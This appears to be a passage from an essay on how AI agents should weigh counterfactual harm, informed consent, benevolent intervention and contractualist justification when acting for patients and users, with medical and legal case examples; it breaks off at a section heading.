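*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows that giving extra weight to harm the action causes can go badly wrong. Someone has to play one round, using either the usual gun, with six chambers and one bullet, or a replacement with seven chambers and one bullet. The replacement lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7, so the player should obviously take it.

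Now let a loss count twice as much as a gain, which corresponds to λ = 1. If the two spins are independent, there are four possibilities:

| With the six-chamber gun | With the seven-chamber gun | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives | Lives | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 |
| Dies | Lives | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 |

Gelman and Mikhaeil score a saved life as 0.5 and a caused death as −1. The replacement scores

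(0.5 × 6/42) − 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21,

so the rule tells the player to keep the deadlier gun. It doesn't take a large weight to get this result, since any λ above 0.2 will do.

They say the calculation goes wrong because it treats the result of a spin as if it were a fact about the player. They suggest giving the player a probability of survival with each gun and comparing those probabilities. The replacement then gets a positive score, 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

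The extra weight can still make sense when the outcome depends on the person. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine an antidote to an otherwise fatal snakebite that fails in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition. A new antidote fails in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as before, but the new antidote would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. In another variation, a company will lose either all customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by 6 or all those whose numbers are divisible by 7. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could be reasonable to treat this loss as random, because although the numbers determine in advance which customers are lost, they don't reflect any relevant difference between people.

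An agent at the clinic would need to know whether patients bleed because of their biology or through bad luck, and a trial can produce the same figures, 10% and 5%, in either case.

| What decides who has a serious event | Harm | Benefit | The agent should switch if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each patient's biology, as in the original example | 0.01 | 0.06 | λ is below 5 |
| Luck, treated as a separate spin for each drug | 0.045 | 0.095 | λ is below about 1.1 |
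| Luck, comparing each patient's risk on the two drugs | 0 | 0.05 | always |

### Going round in circles

*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises a different problem, which arises with more than two treatments and more than two outcomes. In its invented example, a patient with latent tuberculosis has six possible outcomes, from worst to best: death, tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

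| Option | Results |
| --- | --- |
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop resistance to strong antibiotics, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop resistance to weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off and the rest worse off. Switching from strong to weak antibiotics helps and hurts the same proportions of patients. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A clinic that made any change that helped at least as many patients as it hurt could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

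Interventionist harm can't produce a circular ranking, because once the clinic has put a value on each outcome, every treatment has a single average and can be ranked by it. With values of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics average 6, weak antibiotics 5 and no treatment about 4.2, though different values can reverse this order.

The example is a good objection to counting how many people gain or lose, which treats losing a cure and gaining a few side effects as equally important. It isn't a problem for the rule that Richens and colleagues proposed, because their measure includes the size of each gain and loss. If benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times harm and λ isn't negative, benefit must exceed harm. Every switch the rule allows therefore raises expected utility, so no series of such switches can lead back to where it began. Sawant and Stensrud note that the circle can't arise when there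 are only two possible outcomes, as in the stroke example.

### Is extra weight on harm irrational?

Gelman and Mikhaeil, and Sawant and Stensrud, had observed that counterfactual harm can conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that this depends on what the preferences are taken to be about. If they are about actual outcomes only, a harm-averse person can break the axioms. But she also cares about what would have happened otherwise, so she distinguishes "the patient died, and would have died anyway" from "the patient died, and would otherwise have lived". Koch and colleagues prove that preferences over these fuller descriptions satisfy the axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility.

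This also removes the contradiction from the tuberculosis example. Giving strong antibiotics instead of nothing and giving strong antibiotics instead of weak ones are separate items in the fuller ranking, so the three comparisons don't form a circle. A decision-maker with all three treatments available can also score them together and get an ordinary ranking, although her preference between two of them may then depend on the third.

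They answer the roulette example by applying its numbers to bail decisions. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if a judge released them before trial, and 6/7 would if she demanded cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm could reasonably choose release.

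Koch and colleagues also find a flaw in Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy. A utility that covers only living and dying doesn't determine how to treat probabilities of living. Two formulas can give the same values for every outcome of living or dying and still lead to opposite choices between the guns. Comparing the two probabilities of survival favors the gun with seven chambers, while a formula that multiplies probabilities together gives −1/21 again.

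So harm aversion is consistent, which answers the charge that it is irrational. But someone who always prefers the deadlier gun may also satisfy every axiom and still be making a terrible choice. Koch and colleagues don't claim that consistency makes a preference good, and they leave the choice of utility to the decision-maker.

They also report that a trial can always determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if that utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. With just two options, such utilities always lead to the same choices as some ordinary utility. So an agent deciding whether to switch a drug can't, in general, give extra weight to harm the switch causes and still get a definite answer from trial data alone.

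### When chance is part of the treatment

Another way to deal with that shortage of data doesn't assume that each patient's fate is fixed. Watson and Beckers use a theory that allows chance to remain even after accounting for everything that affects a patient. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) presents this theory as a compromise between Pearl, who defends counterfactuals, and Dawid, who doubts them.

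Watson and Beckers reuse the trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, and add invented data on patients who chose their own treatment. They then calculate the largest λ for which treatment is certain to be the right choice.

| What the decision-maker knows or assumes | Harm | Treatment is right up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial results only | 0 to 21% | λ = 1.33 |
| Trial results and data on patients' own choices | 0 to 16% | λ = 1.75 |
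| The same, and treatment lowers nobody's chance of recovery | 0 to 11.5% | λ = 2.44 |
| The same, and nobody who would recover untreated fails to recover with treatment | 0 | any λ |

The assumption in the third row is much weaker than the one in the fourth, and the data can sometimes disprove it. It is enough to justify treatment for a doctor with λ = 2, whom the data alone would leave undecided. Dawid and Senn were therefore too quick to infer that the rule is useless because nobody can measure the harm exactly. But the assumption helps less when bad outcomes are rare. At the clinic, with only the trial totals, it lowers the upper limit on harm from 5% to about 4.7% and extends the guarantee from λ = 1 to about 1.06.

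Oddly, the theory can also count patients as harmed by a change that makes no difference to their risk. Suppose that a new pill is identical to the old one and that 10% of patients have a serious event on either, purely by chance. The calculation treats a patient's outcomes on the two pills as independent, so 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of patients count as harmed by the change and another 9% as helped. Watson and Beckers accept this and suggest a lower λ than one would use if each patient's outcome were fixed. They propose using the harm calculated for an ineffective treatment as a reference point. That seems sensible, but it means that a developer can't choose λ on moral grounds alone, because the right value also depends on how much of the outcome is due to chance.

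### Harm compared with what?

All the clinic's figures so far use the old drug as the baseline. Watson and Beckers set aside whether withholding treatment is the right default, but the answer can change the verdict. Sarvet and Stensrud observe that withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to someone it would save. The two choices look different only to someone who already counts giving the drug as "doing" something.

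Whether the agent counts as causing a harm can depend on the baseline. If the new drug is standard practice and the agent leaves its patients on the old one, 60 patients have strokes that the new drug would have prevented. Measured against standard practice, the agent caused those strokes, although it did nothing.

Gelman and Mikhaeil mention two real reasons for favouring the existing treatment, the cost of making changes and people's wish to keep control over their own lives. An agent can account for these directly. Ben-Michael and colleagues, for instance, include a separate term for the cost of treating. Extra weight on harm is a poor substitute because the penalty it adds grows with the number of people who might lose, regardless of how easy the change is to make.

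Two hypothetical clinics have identical patients, but one uses the old drug and the other uses the new one. Each has an agent with λ = 6 that takes its clinic's current drug as the baseline. At the first clinic, switching would prevent 60 strokes and cause 10 bleeds, and the agent refuses because it counts the bleeds as 70. At the second, going back to the old drug would prevent 10 bleeds and cause 60 strokes, so its agent also refuses. The first clinic continues to have 100 serious events per 1,000 patients and the second has 50, only because they started with different drugs.

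## Asking the affected person first

None of these agents consults its patients, though most of the 1,000 could answer a message and many would have a view on whether a 6% chance of avoiding a stroke is worth a 1% chance of a bleed. According to the third answer, the agent may not take that gamble for them just because the odds are good. It must give each patient the figures and follow her decision, even if she refuses a drug that would halve her risk of a stroke.

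The idea of asking first comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a doctor may not legitimately carry out a substantial intervention on a capable adult without her consent, unless other people are in severe danger. This holds even if every expert recommends the intervention and it would help her. Philosophers disagree about why she should have this veto.

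One reason to ask patients first is to protect their welfare, since they usually know their own good better than their doctors do and care about it more. The clinic's agent can't tell which patients consider a bleed more than six times as bad as a stroke, so asking them leads to better decisions by their own standards. But this reason weakens as prediction improves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients will refuse treatments that an algorithm or language model can reliably predict they would be glad to have had. If protecting people's welfare is the only reason to ask, an agent with such a predictor doesn't need to ask.

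Another reason to ask is that the decision belongs to the patient. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, and doctors who respect her refusal clearly don't do so for the sake of her health. Philosophers usually explain this by her autonomy, but autonomy doesn't explain every case. Suppose a man refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts, and nobody has time to correct him. His refusal is too ill-informed to count as autonomous, yet surgeons still may not operate on him by force. Similarly, a doctor may look at a mole on a patient's cheek without asking but must ask before examining his testicles, although neither act interferes with the patient's plans. Some philosophers conclude that each person has a domain, including her body, over which she has the final say whether or not she is well informed. On that view,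 even a perfect prediction of her answer is no substitute for asking her.

### What makes consent valid

Ethicists usually require four things:

- Capacity. The patient must be able to understand the choice and make a decision. Someone with advanced dementia may not be.
- Disclosure. She must receive the information that matters. A message saying only that the new drug halves her risk leaves out the bleeds.
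- Understanding. She must grasp what she has read. A patient who thinks that "1%" refers to a mild nosebleed has not.
- Voluntariness. She must be free to refuse. A patient isn't free if the clinic threatens to drop her.

The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* reproduces a longer list by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. It includes a recommendation from the doctor and separates the patient's decision in favour of a plan from her authorisation of it. A patient who replies that the new drug sounds better may have decided, but she has not yet told the agent to go ahead.

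Understanding is the most disputed of these requirements. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, observe that people who take part in clinical research often poorly understand the risks they were told about. On the standard view, their consent was invalid. Millum and Bromwich question that view's assumption that people must understand everything researchers have to disclose. The doctor's conduct also seems to matter. If a patient ignores a simple explanation that she could easily have followed, it is hard to blame the doctor for her ignorance. But a doctor who notices that she has misunderstood a serious risk should still explain it again, and an AI agent has less excuse than a busy doctor for not doing so, because it can easily repeat an explanation.

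### From the doctor's custom to the patient's question

Courts have argued mostly about what doctors must disclose. By the early 1970s, many American courts recognised a duty to tell patients about risks, but most of them defined that duty by what doctors customarily disclosed. The leading case against that approach is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

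Jerry Canterbury was 19 and had severe pain between his shoulder blades. In February 1959 the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on his spine without telling him that the operation could cause paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches when the case came to trial nine years later. Spence testified that paralysis follows about 1% of such operations. He thought it bad practice to tell patients about this risk, because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

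The judges doubted that doctors had any settled custom about disclosure. They also objected that a rule based on custom would let the profession decide how much its patients may know. Instead, they required doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding whether to go ahead. The doctor must also describe the alternatives and the likely result of having no treatment, but needn't list every remote risk or mention dangers that everybody knows about, such as infection. The court left it to a jury to decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis was material.

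To win damages, a patient also had to show that a prudent person in his position would have refused the treatment if told of the risk. The D.C. Circuit preferred this test to relying on the patient's own testimony, which bitterness and hindsight could distort. The test disadvantages people with unusual priorities. Someone who dreads bleeding far more than most people do could lose her case even if she would have refused the clinic's new drug, because a prudent person would have accepted it.

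The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a larger risk. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and just over five feet tall. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and she faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't tell her. When a baby's shoulders get stuck, simple manoeuvres usually free it. The judgment puts the risk of an injury to the nerves of the arm at about 0.2% and the risk of cerebral palsy or death at less than 0.1%. Montgomery's son was born in 1999 with both cerebral palsy and a nerve injury, which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

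McLellan explained that if she mentioned the danger, most women would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The Scottish courts found for the health board because a responsible body of doctors would have said no more than she did. The Supreme Court overturned that decision and adopted a test close to the American one. It added, from Australian law, that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would probably consider it significant. The patient in the Australian case was already blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other.

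The justices refused to define a material risk by a percentage, because how much a risk matters also depends on how it would affect the patient's life, what she hopes to gain from the treatment and what else is available. The lower courts had concentrated on the very small chance of a grave injury to the baby. The justices pointed to the 9–10% chance of an emergency that is also dangerous and frightening for the mother, with heavy bleeding in 11% of cases and severe tears in 3.8%. They added that a doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature.

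Spence and McLellan both kept quiet because they expected patients to make the wrong choice. An agent that maximised expected benefit would often have the same reason to keep quiet. If 100 of the clinic's patients would refuse the new drug, asking everyone raises the expected number of serious events from 50 to 55, so by the agent's own calculation, asking does harm. Both courts rejected this as a reason for silence. They allow a doctor to withhold information if hearing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to stop the patient from making a choice the doctor disagrees with. A patient may also tell her doctor that she would rather not hear about the risks.

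### Which options the patient hears about

A patient can weigh only the options that someone tells her about. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2023, concerned an option that a doctor hadn't mentioned. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, died in April 2012 after fluid around his heart compressed it. Four days earlier, a cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, had visited him on the ward. McCulloch had previously been admitted with signs of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Doctors commonly prescribe anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen for it. But he told Dr Labinjoh he had no pain, and the diagnosis was unclear, so she didn't consider the drugs appropriate and didn't mention them. His family argued that he would have taken the drugs and survived.

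The dispute was about whether the drugs would help a patient who wasn't in pain, rather than about the size of a risk. The medical experts disagreed, and no clinical trial had settled the matter. The justices unanimously held that deciding which treatments are reasonable alternatives is a matter of professional judgment. A doctor isn't negligent for leaving one out if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, provided that this opinion stands up to logical analysis. The judgment gives the example of a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and properly concludes that only four are reasonable. She needn't mention the other six, but she must explain all four, including those she doesn't recommend, along with their material risks. She must also discuss having no treatment if that is reasonable.

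The family's lawyer said that this would severely weaken the patient's right to choose. The justices replied that the alternative was to make doctors describe treatments they considered unsuitable, and that too much information can be as unhelpful as too little. Someone has to shorten the list, but whoever does so has a great deal of influence over the answer. If the clinic's agent left out the third drug, on which only 30 patients in 1,000 have a serious event, patients might gladly consent to the switch without knowing that they had a better option. The law protects patients by requiring that a body of doctors would have left out the same options. But for many of the tasks that people give to AI agents, no profession has worked out which options are reasonable.

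### When the person can't answer

As the D.C. Circuit describes it, the emergency exception in American law applies only when the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, and when the harm from not treating her is imminent and outweighs the harm the treatment could cause. The doctor should still try to get a relative's agreement if there is time.

A patient at the clinic who hasn't replied to a message doesn't meet these conditions. She can still decide for herself, and a stroke isn't imminent. If the patients' risks are spread evenly over a year, switching everyone prevents about one serious event a week, so waiting a week for replies adds roughly 0.1 percentage points to each patient's risk. That added risk matters across the whole clinic and is a good reason to send reminders, but it isn't an emergency for any one patient.

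For patients who will never be able to answer, courts and legislatures have mainly used two standards. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would have chosen, judging by her earlier statements and values. A best-interests decision aims at what is best for her. In practice the two overlap. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs these decisions in England and Wales, uses the best-interests standard but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, to consult those who care for her where practicable, and to consider whether she may regain capacity.

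The standards can still conflict. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia had always said, after watching her father die of a bleed, that she would rather risk a stroke than a bleed. Under substituted judgment, the agent would keep her on the old drug. Under a best-interests standard, it would have to give her views serious weight but might still decide that halving her stroke risk matters more. If she had never expressed a relevant view, the agent would have little basis for substituted judgment and would probably have to decide by expected benefit to her.

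Research without consent needs a stronger justification, because part of its purpose is to help future patients. In the United States, a federal regulation in force since 1996 (21 CFR 50.24) permits it in emergencies under strict conditions:

- The patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- The patients can't consent, the treatment can't wait until someone consents for them, and nobody could have identified them beforehand.
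- Each patient stands to benefit directly, at a risk that is reasonable given her condition and the standard treatment.
- Researchers couldn't practicably do the study any other way.
- They consult the communities where it will take place, publicise it before and afterwards, and try to contact a relative in the time available.

According to LIMSWiki's *Informed consent*, the public first heard of this rule through the controversy over a study of PolyHeme, a blood substitute. Researchers gave it to injured patients in ambulances, which didn't carry blood. Critics objected that some patients kept receiving it in hospital, where doctors had real blood and could no longer say the existing treatment was unsatisfactory.

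### Helping without being asked

Outside medicine, many legal systems have a much older doctrine for people who help without being asked, called negotiorum gestio, or the management of another's affairs. Suppose a pipe bursts in a house while its owner is abroad, and a neighbour breaks a window without his permission to get in and calls a plumber. The doctrine determines whether she must pay for the window or he must reimburse her for the plumber.

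The Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code that European legal scholars published in 2009, sets rules for helping someone who hasn't asked for help, which it calls benevolent intervention in another's affairs. The helper must act mainly to benefit the other person and must have a reasonable ground for doing so. She has no such ground if she had a reasonable opportunity to find out what he wanted and didn't take it, or if she should have known that he would object. While helping, she must take reasonable care, tell him as soon as she reasonably can and seek his consent to anything further. If she meets these conditions, she can recover her reasonable expenses even if her help fails. If her carelessness causes damage, she is liable for it, though a court may reduce the amount because of her reasons for helping.

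Under German law, a helper who should have realised that the owner didn't want her to intervene is liable for the resulting damage even if she did the work carefully. A helper who acts to avert an imminent danger is liable only for gross negligence or deliberate harm. English law has no general doctrine of this kind.

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so any liability would fall on its developer or on whoever put it to use, but the doctrine is still a good guide to how an agent should behave. Suppose a user's home insurance will lapse at midnight while she is on a long flight, and she could cancel a renewal the next day. The agent can't reach her, the loss could be large and she would almost certainly want the cover, so it should renew the policy and tell her when she lands. If she had said last month that she was changing insurers, it should not renew. If she were at her desk, it should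 ask her first. Because agents can usually send a message, the duty to find out what the person wants would rule out most help that the person hasn't asked for.

The doctrine also judges the helper by what she could have known when she acted, so it protects someone who took a sensible risk that turned out badly.

### Preventing harm and conferring a benefit

In the burst-pipe case, the neighbour is protecting the owner from a loss. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that this makes a large moral difference. In her view, we may generally impose a lesser harm on someone without his consent to save him from a greater one, as long as nothing suggests that he would object, but we may not generally impose the same harm to give him a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't consist in preventing or relieving harm. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility,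 and the Significance of Harm’*, a handout for a course on the philosophy of law, illustrates this with a burn. It may be permissible to burn a man's arm to keep his face from burning, but it's much less clear that we may burn his arm to make his face staggeringly attractive.

In Shiffrin's own example, a man called Wealthy wants to give away some of his money but can't contact the recipients, and can only get it to them by dropping gold ingots from the air. One ingot breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who gets to keep the gold and may be better off on balance. Shiffrin holds that Unlucky can still demand damages, even if the chance of hitting anyone was very low, whereas a rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him from the water owes him nothing.

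Shiffrin's position rests on a different view of harm from that of Richens and colleagues, who compare a person's outcome with a baseline. She objects that such a comparison counts moving one person from a utility of 422 to 421 as a harm and moving another from −5 to 0 as a benefit, although the first is still doing very well and the second is not. She treats harms as conditions that are bad in themselves, such as pain and injury, which create a "significant chasm" between a person's will and her circumstances.

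Shiffrin's view has more sensible implications for the two clinics whose agents refused to change drugs. A stroke and a bleed are both harms, whichever drug a clinic started with. Moving to the new drug removes a 6% risk of a stroke but adds a 1% risk of a bleed, and moving back does the opposite. Her principle can therefore count in favour of the first change and against the second. But applying it this way requires treating a small risk as a lesser harm than a large one. The drowning man whose arm is broken is also rescued, whereas the 10 patients who bleed get no rescue, and a bleed is just as bad as the stroke that the drug was meant to prevent.

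The principle is stricter about financial gains. Alice's harm-averse assistant would multiply her investment by 20 unless its λ was very high. But if Alice is already comfortable, the extra money is a pure benefit, and on Shiffrin's view the assistant should not gamble for it without asking her.

The MIT handout raises several objections:

- Falling gold can kill. Most people would not risk death for an ingot, so Wealthy's conduct would be wrong even if he hit nobody. If the worst possible result were a broken arm, the verdict would be less obvious.
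- Money and bodily injury may be too different to compare. If there is no fact about whether Unlucky is better off overall, his case can't show that it's wrong to harm people for their overall benefit.
- A single scale may be able to produce the same asymmetry. If losses from some reference point count for more than equal gains, causing a harm will usually be worse than failing to confer a benefit. This version would still depend on the choice of reference point, which is part of what Shiffrin objects to.
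- The drowning man would have agreed to a broken arm, whereas Unlucky might not have agreed to his. Perhaps the likely consent explains the difference between them, and harm and benefit have nothing to do with it.

Shiffrin answers the last objection by saying that the asymmetry remains even when both people are equally likely to consent. The handout raises doubts about this. She also says that consent to benefits is harder to predict because their value varies more from person to person. That seems right, but it supports the objection as much as it supports her view. If preventing harm is easier to justify mainly because nearly everyone wants it, an agent that knows a user well could rely on what that user wants. An agent dealing with strangers would still do well to follow Shiffrin's rule.

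Shiffrin's argument was originally about "wrongful life" suits, in which children seek damages for having been born with a painful condition. McMahan's *Compensation for Wrongful Life* points out that parents who conceive at a different time have a different child, so these children often can't claim that they could have had a better life. Shiffrin compares them to Unlucky, because being born saves nobody from harm but brings burdens the child never agreed to. Since that is true of everyone, parents would be liable for harms to almost every child. Shiffrin accepts this conclusion, but the handout suggests that many people will be surer that it's false than that her premises are true.

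### Permission in advance

A patient usually consents to one operation, but a user may ask an AI agent to manage her affairs for months, during which it takes thousands of steps. Asking her to approve each one would defeat the purpose of delegating. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such requests would probably fail anyway, since cookie banners have taught people to click without reading. The user can instead give permission in advance. The actions, costs and side effects she has agreed to make up the agent's scope of autonomy.

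It is hard to work out what a general permission covers, because people consent to an act under some description, and a vague description is easy to read broadly. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, imagines a hospital patient who lets a robot nurse help with her "daily care". The nurse delegates delivering her medicine to a pharmacy robot, which delegates giving it to her to a third robot. Each step may seem reasonable, but three hours later the third robot, which has no information about the original conversation, is giving her a drug she never discussed.

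Haklidir proposes a score, from 0 to 1, for deciding when to ask again. In the hospital example it is

(0.4 × irreversibility) + (0.2 × delay) + (0.2 × number of handovers) + (0.2 × vagueness),

with each item also on a scale from 0 to 1. For giving the medicine, Haklidir sets irreversibility and handovers at 0.6 each, delay at 0.375 and vagueness at 0.3, which makes the score 0.495. That is above a threshold of 0.45, so the robots must go back to the patient. Moving her pillow scores 0.215 and can go ahead. Anything irreversible needs fresh consent whatever its score, and no robot may pass a permission on to another unless the patient has allowed it.

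These numbers are illustrative, and Haklidir says that the weights and the threshold need testing. The score also leaves out how likely the action is to hurt the patient, and how badly. If the robot nurse gave her the same medicine immediately, with no delay and only one handover, the score would fall to 0.34, below the threshold, although she would still not have agreed to take any medicine. Haklidir's system has a separate check, which seems more important than the score, that would catch this by comparing the action with a list of what she authorised.

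The Utah acne pilot has a similar weakness, because patients agree before the AI has chosen a drug. An agent could reduce the problem by treating the first agreement as permission to draw up a plan, then asking again about the specific drug and its risks.

A person must also be able to withdraw permission. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes that when several agents share a task, a user's change of mind may not reach all of them, and some may continue as if she still agreed. Contract law offers her limited help. *Anumati* (2026) points out that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, a contract made by an electronic agent can bind the user even if she doesn't know about it. Medicine is stricter, since a surgeon needs the patient's agreement to the particular operation.

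### Permission from someone else

The user's permission isn't enough when the agent's action affects other people. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) gives the example of an agent that posts a photograph of Alice with her friends. Alice has agreed to the post, but it also affects her friends' privacy, so the agent needs their consent too. Singh proposes that, ideally, everyone an action harms or might harm must consent to it.

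Singh holds that consent must be visible to others. The person giving it must be free from coercion, mentally fit and paying attention, and she must have true and complete beliefs about what she is agreeing to. She must also meet legal requirements, such as a minimum age, and the party seeking her consent must not mislead or dominate her. The usual practice in computing of publishing terms and having people accept them fails several of these conditions. Few people can work out how a company will combine and share their information, and users can't negotiate the terms.

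Singh also uses the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between acting wrongly and being culpable. Someone who acts without the other person's true consent does wrong, but is culpable only if she didn't believe she had it. An agent that relies on a forged approval could therefore do wrong without anyone being to blame for its decision. Singh adds that writers on consent mostly judge violations afterwards, whereas an agent needs to establish before it acts whether it has valid consent.

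Later work mostly confirms that users can't give permission on behalf of the person affected. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people should be able to delegate their own access to websites to an agent, provided the agent keeps to the limits that bind the user. On that principle, someone who may not change her neighbour's prescription can't authorise her agent to do it either. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way for outsiders to verify whom an agent represents and what that person has permitted. This would let the neighbouring clinic identify who had sent an agent to buy up its scarce medicine, but it wouldn't show that the clinic's patients had agreed to go without.

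*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined. The people affected rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent did. The person who needs a remedy is often someone other than the user, who chose the agent and can complain about it.

Parents have authority to decide for their young children, and a court-appointed guardian may have it for an adult. A woman doesn't gain that authority over her father by paying for an agent to help her manage his medicines, so the agent needs to know whether he can still decide for himself and, if he can't, whether she has the authority to decide for him.

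Singh's ideal becomes unworkable when an action affects many people slightly. Suppose the clinic's agent asks all 1,000 patients at the neighbouring clinic to accept an extra 1% risk. A single refusal would block a change that prevents 50 serious events. If each patient independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only about 37%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance that all of them agree is less than one in 20,000.

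Medical consent avoids this problem by covering only certain kinds of action. Patients can veto what a doctor does to their own bodies, but someone waiting for an organ can't veto another patient's transplant on the grounds that it lengthens her wait. Medical consent also doesn't cover most of the risks that people impose on one another. An agent that orders groceries puts a van on the road, which slightly raises the risk to every pedestrian on the route, and the agent has no way to ask them. If the agent may place the order, it must be for some reason other than the pedestrians' consent.

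## Justifying the risk to each affected person

One possible reason is that the agent could justify the order to each pedestrian, even though none of them has agreed to it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of right and wrong, called contractualism, on this idea in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. He argued that an action is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. An agent that follows this theory doesn't have to ask anyone, but it has to compare the objections each person could make to a principle with the objections other people could make to the alternatives.

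In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) explains that each person may object to a principle only on her own behalf. She can't object that it also burdens a thousand other people, or that it makes the world worse. Her complaint may concern more than her well-being, since Scanlon's examples include losing control over one's own body and being unable to rely on other people's assurances. But she can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens her if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. In effect, the agent finds the strongest complaint any one person has against each option, then takes the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

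*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. If losses simply add up, enough disappointed viewers would justify leaving Jones where he is. Scanlon would rescue him however many viewers there were, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

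When the strongest complaints on both sides are equal, Scanlon favors the side with more people. He reasoned that otherwise the extra people on that side could object that their presence made no difference. Otsuka and others dispute that reasoning, but Rüger still finds the conclusion highly plausible.

Suppose the clinic's agent knew exactly what each drug would do to every patient and had to prescribe the same one for everybody. The strongest complaint against switching would come from a patient who has a bleed and would otherwise have stayed well, while the strongest complaint against keeping the old drug would come from one who has a stroke that the new drug would have prevented. These harms are equally bad, so the 60 patients spared a stroke outweigh the 10 who have a bleed, and the agent should switch. Comparing expected benefits also favors switching, but the contractualist's answer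 depends on the two harms being equally bad. If a bleed were clearly worse than a stroke, a strict contractualist would keep the old drug however many strokes the new one prevented.

This comparison gives the same weight to causing a bleed and failing to prevent a stroke. A contractualist could instead treat harm from the agent's own action as an additional ground for complaint, much as the harm-averse rule does with λ.

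### A million children

In practice the agent knows only the odds, and contractualists disagree about what people can complain of when a risk with good odds turns out badly. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, illustrates the disagreement with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. There are three candidate vaccines, but only enough capacity to produce one.

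| Vaccine | What happens to the children |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | All survive, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and an independent 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine doesn't work |
| 3 | 999,000 survive unharmed, and 1,000 children with a known genetic peculiarity, whose identities are also known, die |

About 1,000 children die with vaccine 2, and exactly 1,000 with vaccine 3. Frick nevertheless prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3.

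His view is called ex ante contractualism because each person's complaint depends on her prospects when the decision is made. For illustration, Rüger values a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 2 is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child and vaccine 1 is worth 8, so no child has a complaint against vaccine 2. With vaccine 3, each of 1,000 particular children would lose a life worth 8 so that the others could avoid a loss of 2.

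Ex post contractualists judge each person's complaint by how that person ends up. With vaccine 2, some child is practically certain to die, and that child's complaint is much stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg. An ex post contractualist therefore chooses vaccine 1 over the other two. Scanlon took this view in his book, but by 2013 he had changed his mind, and he credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

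### The case for judging by prospects

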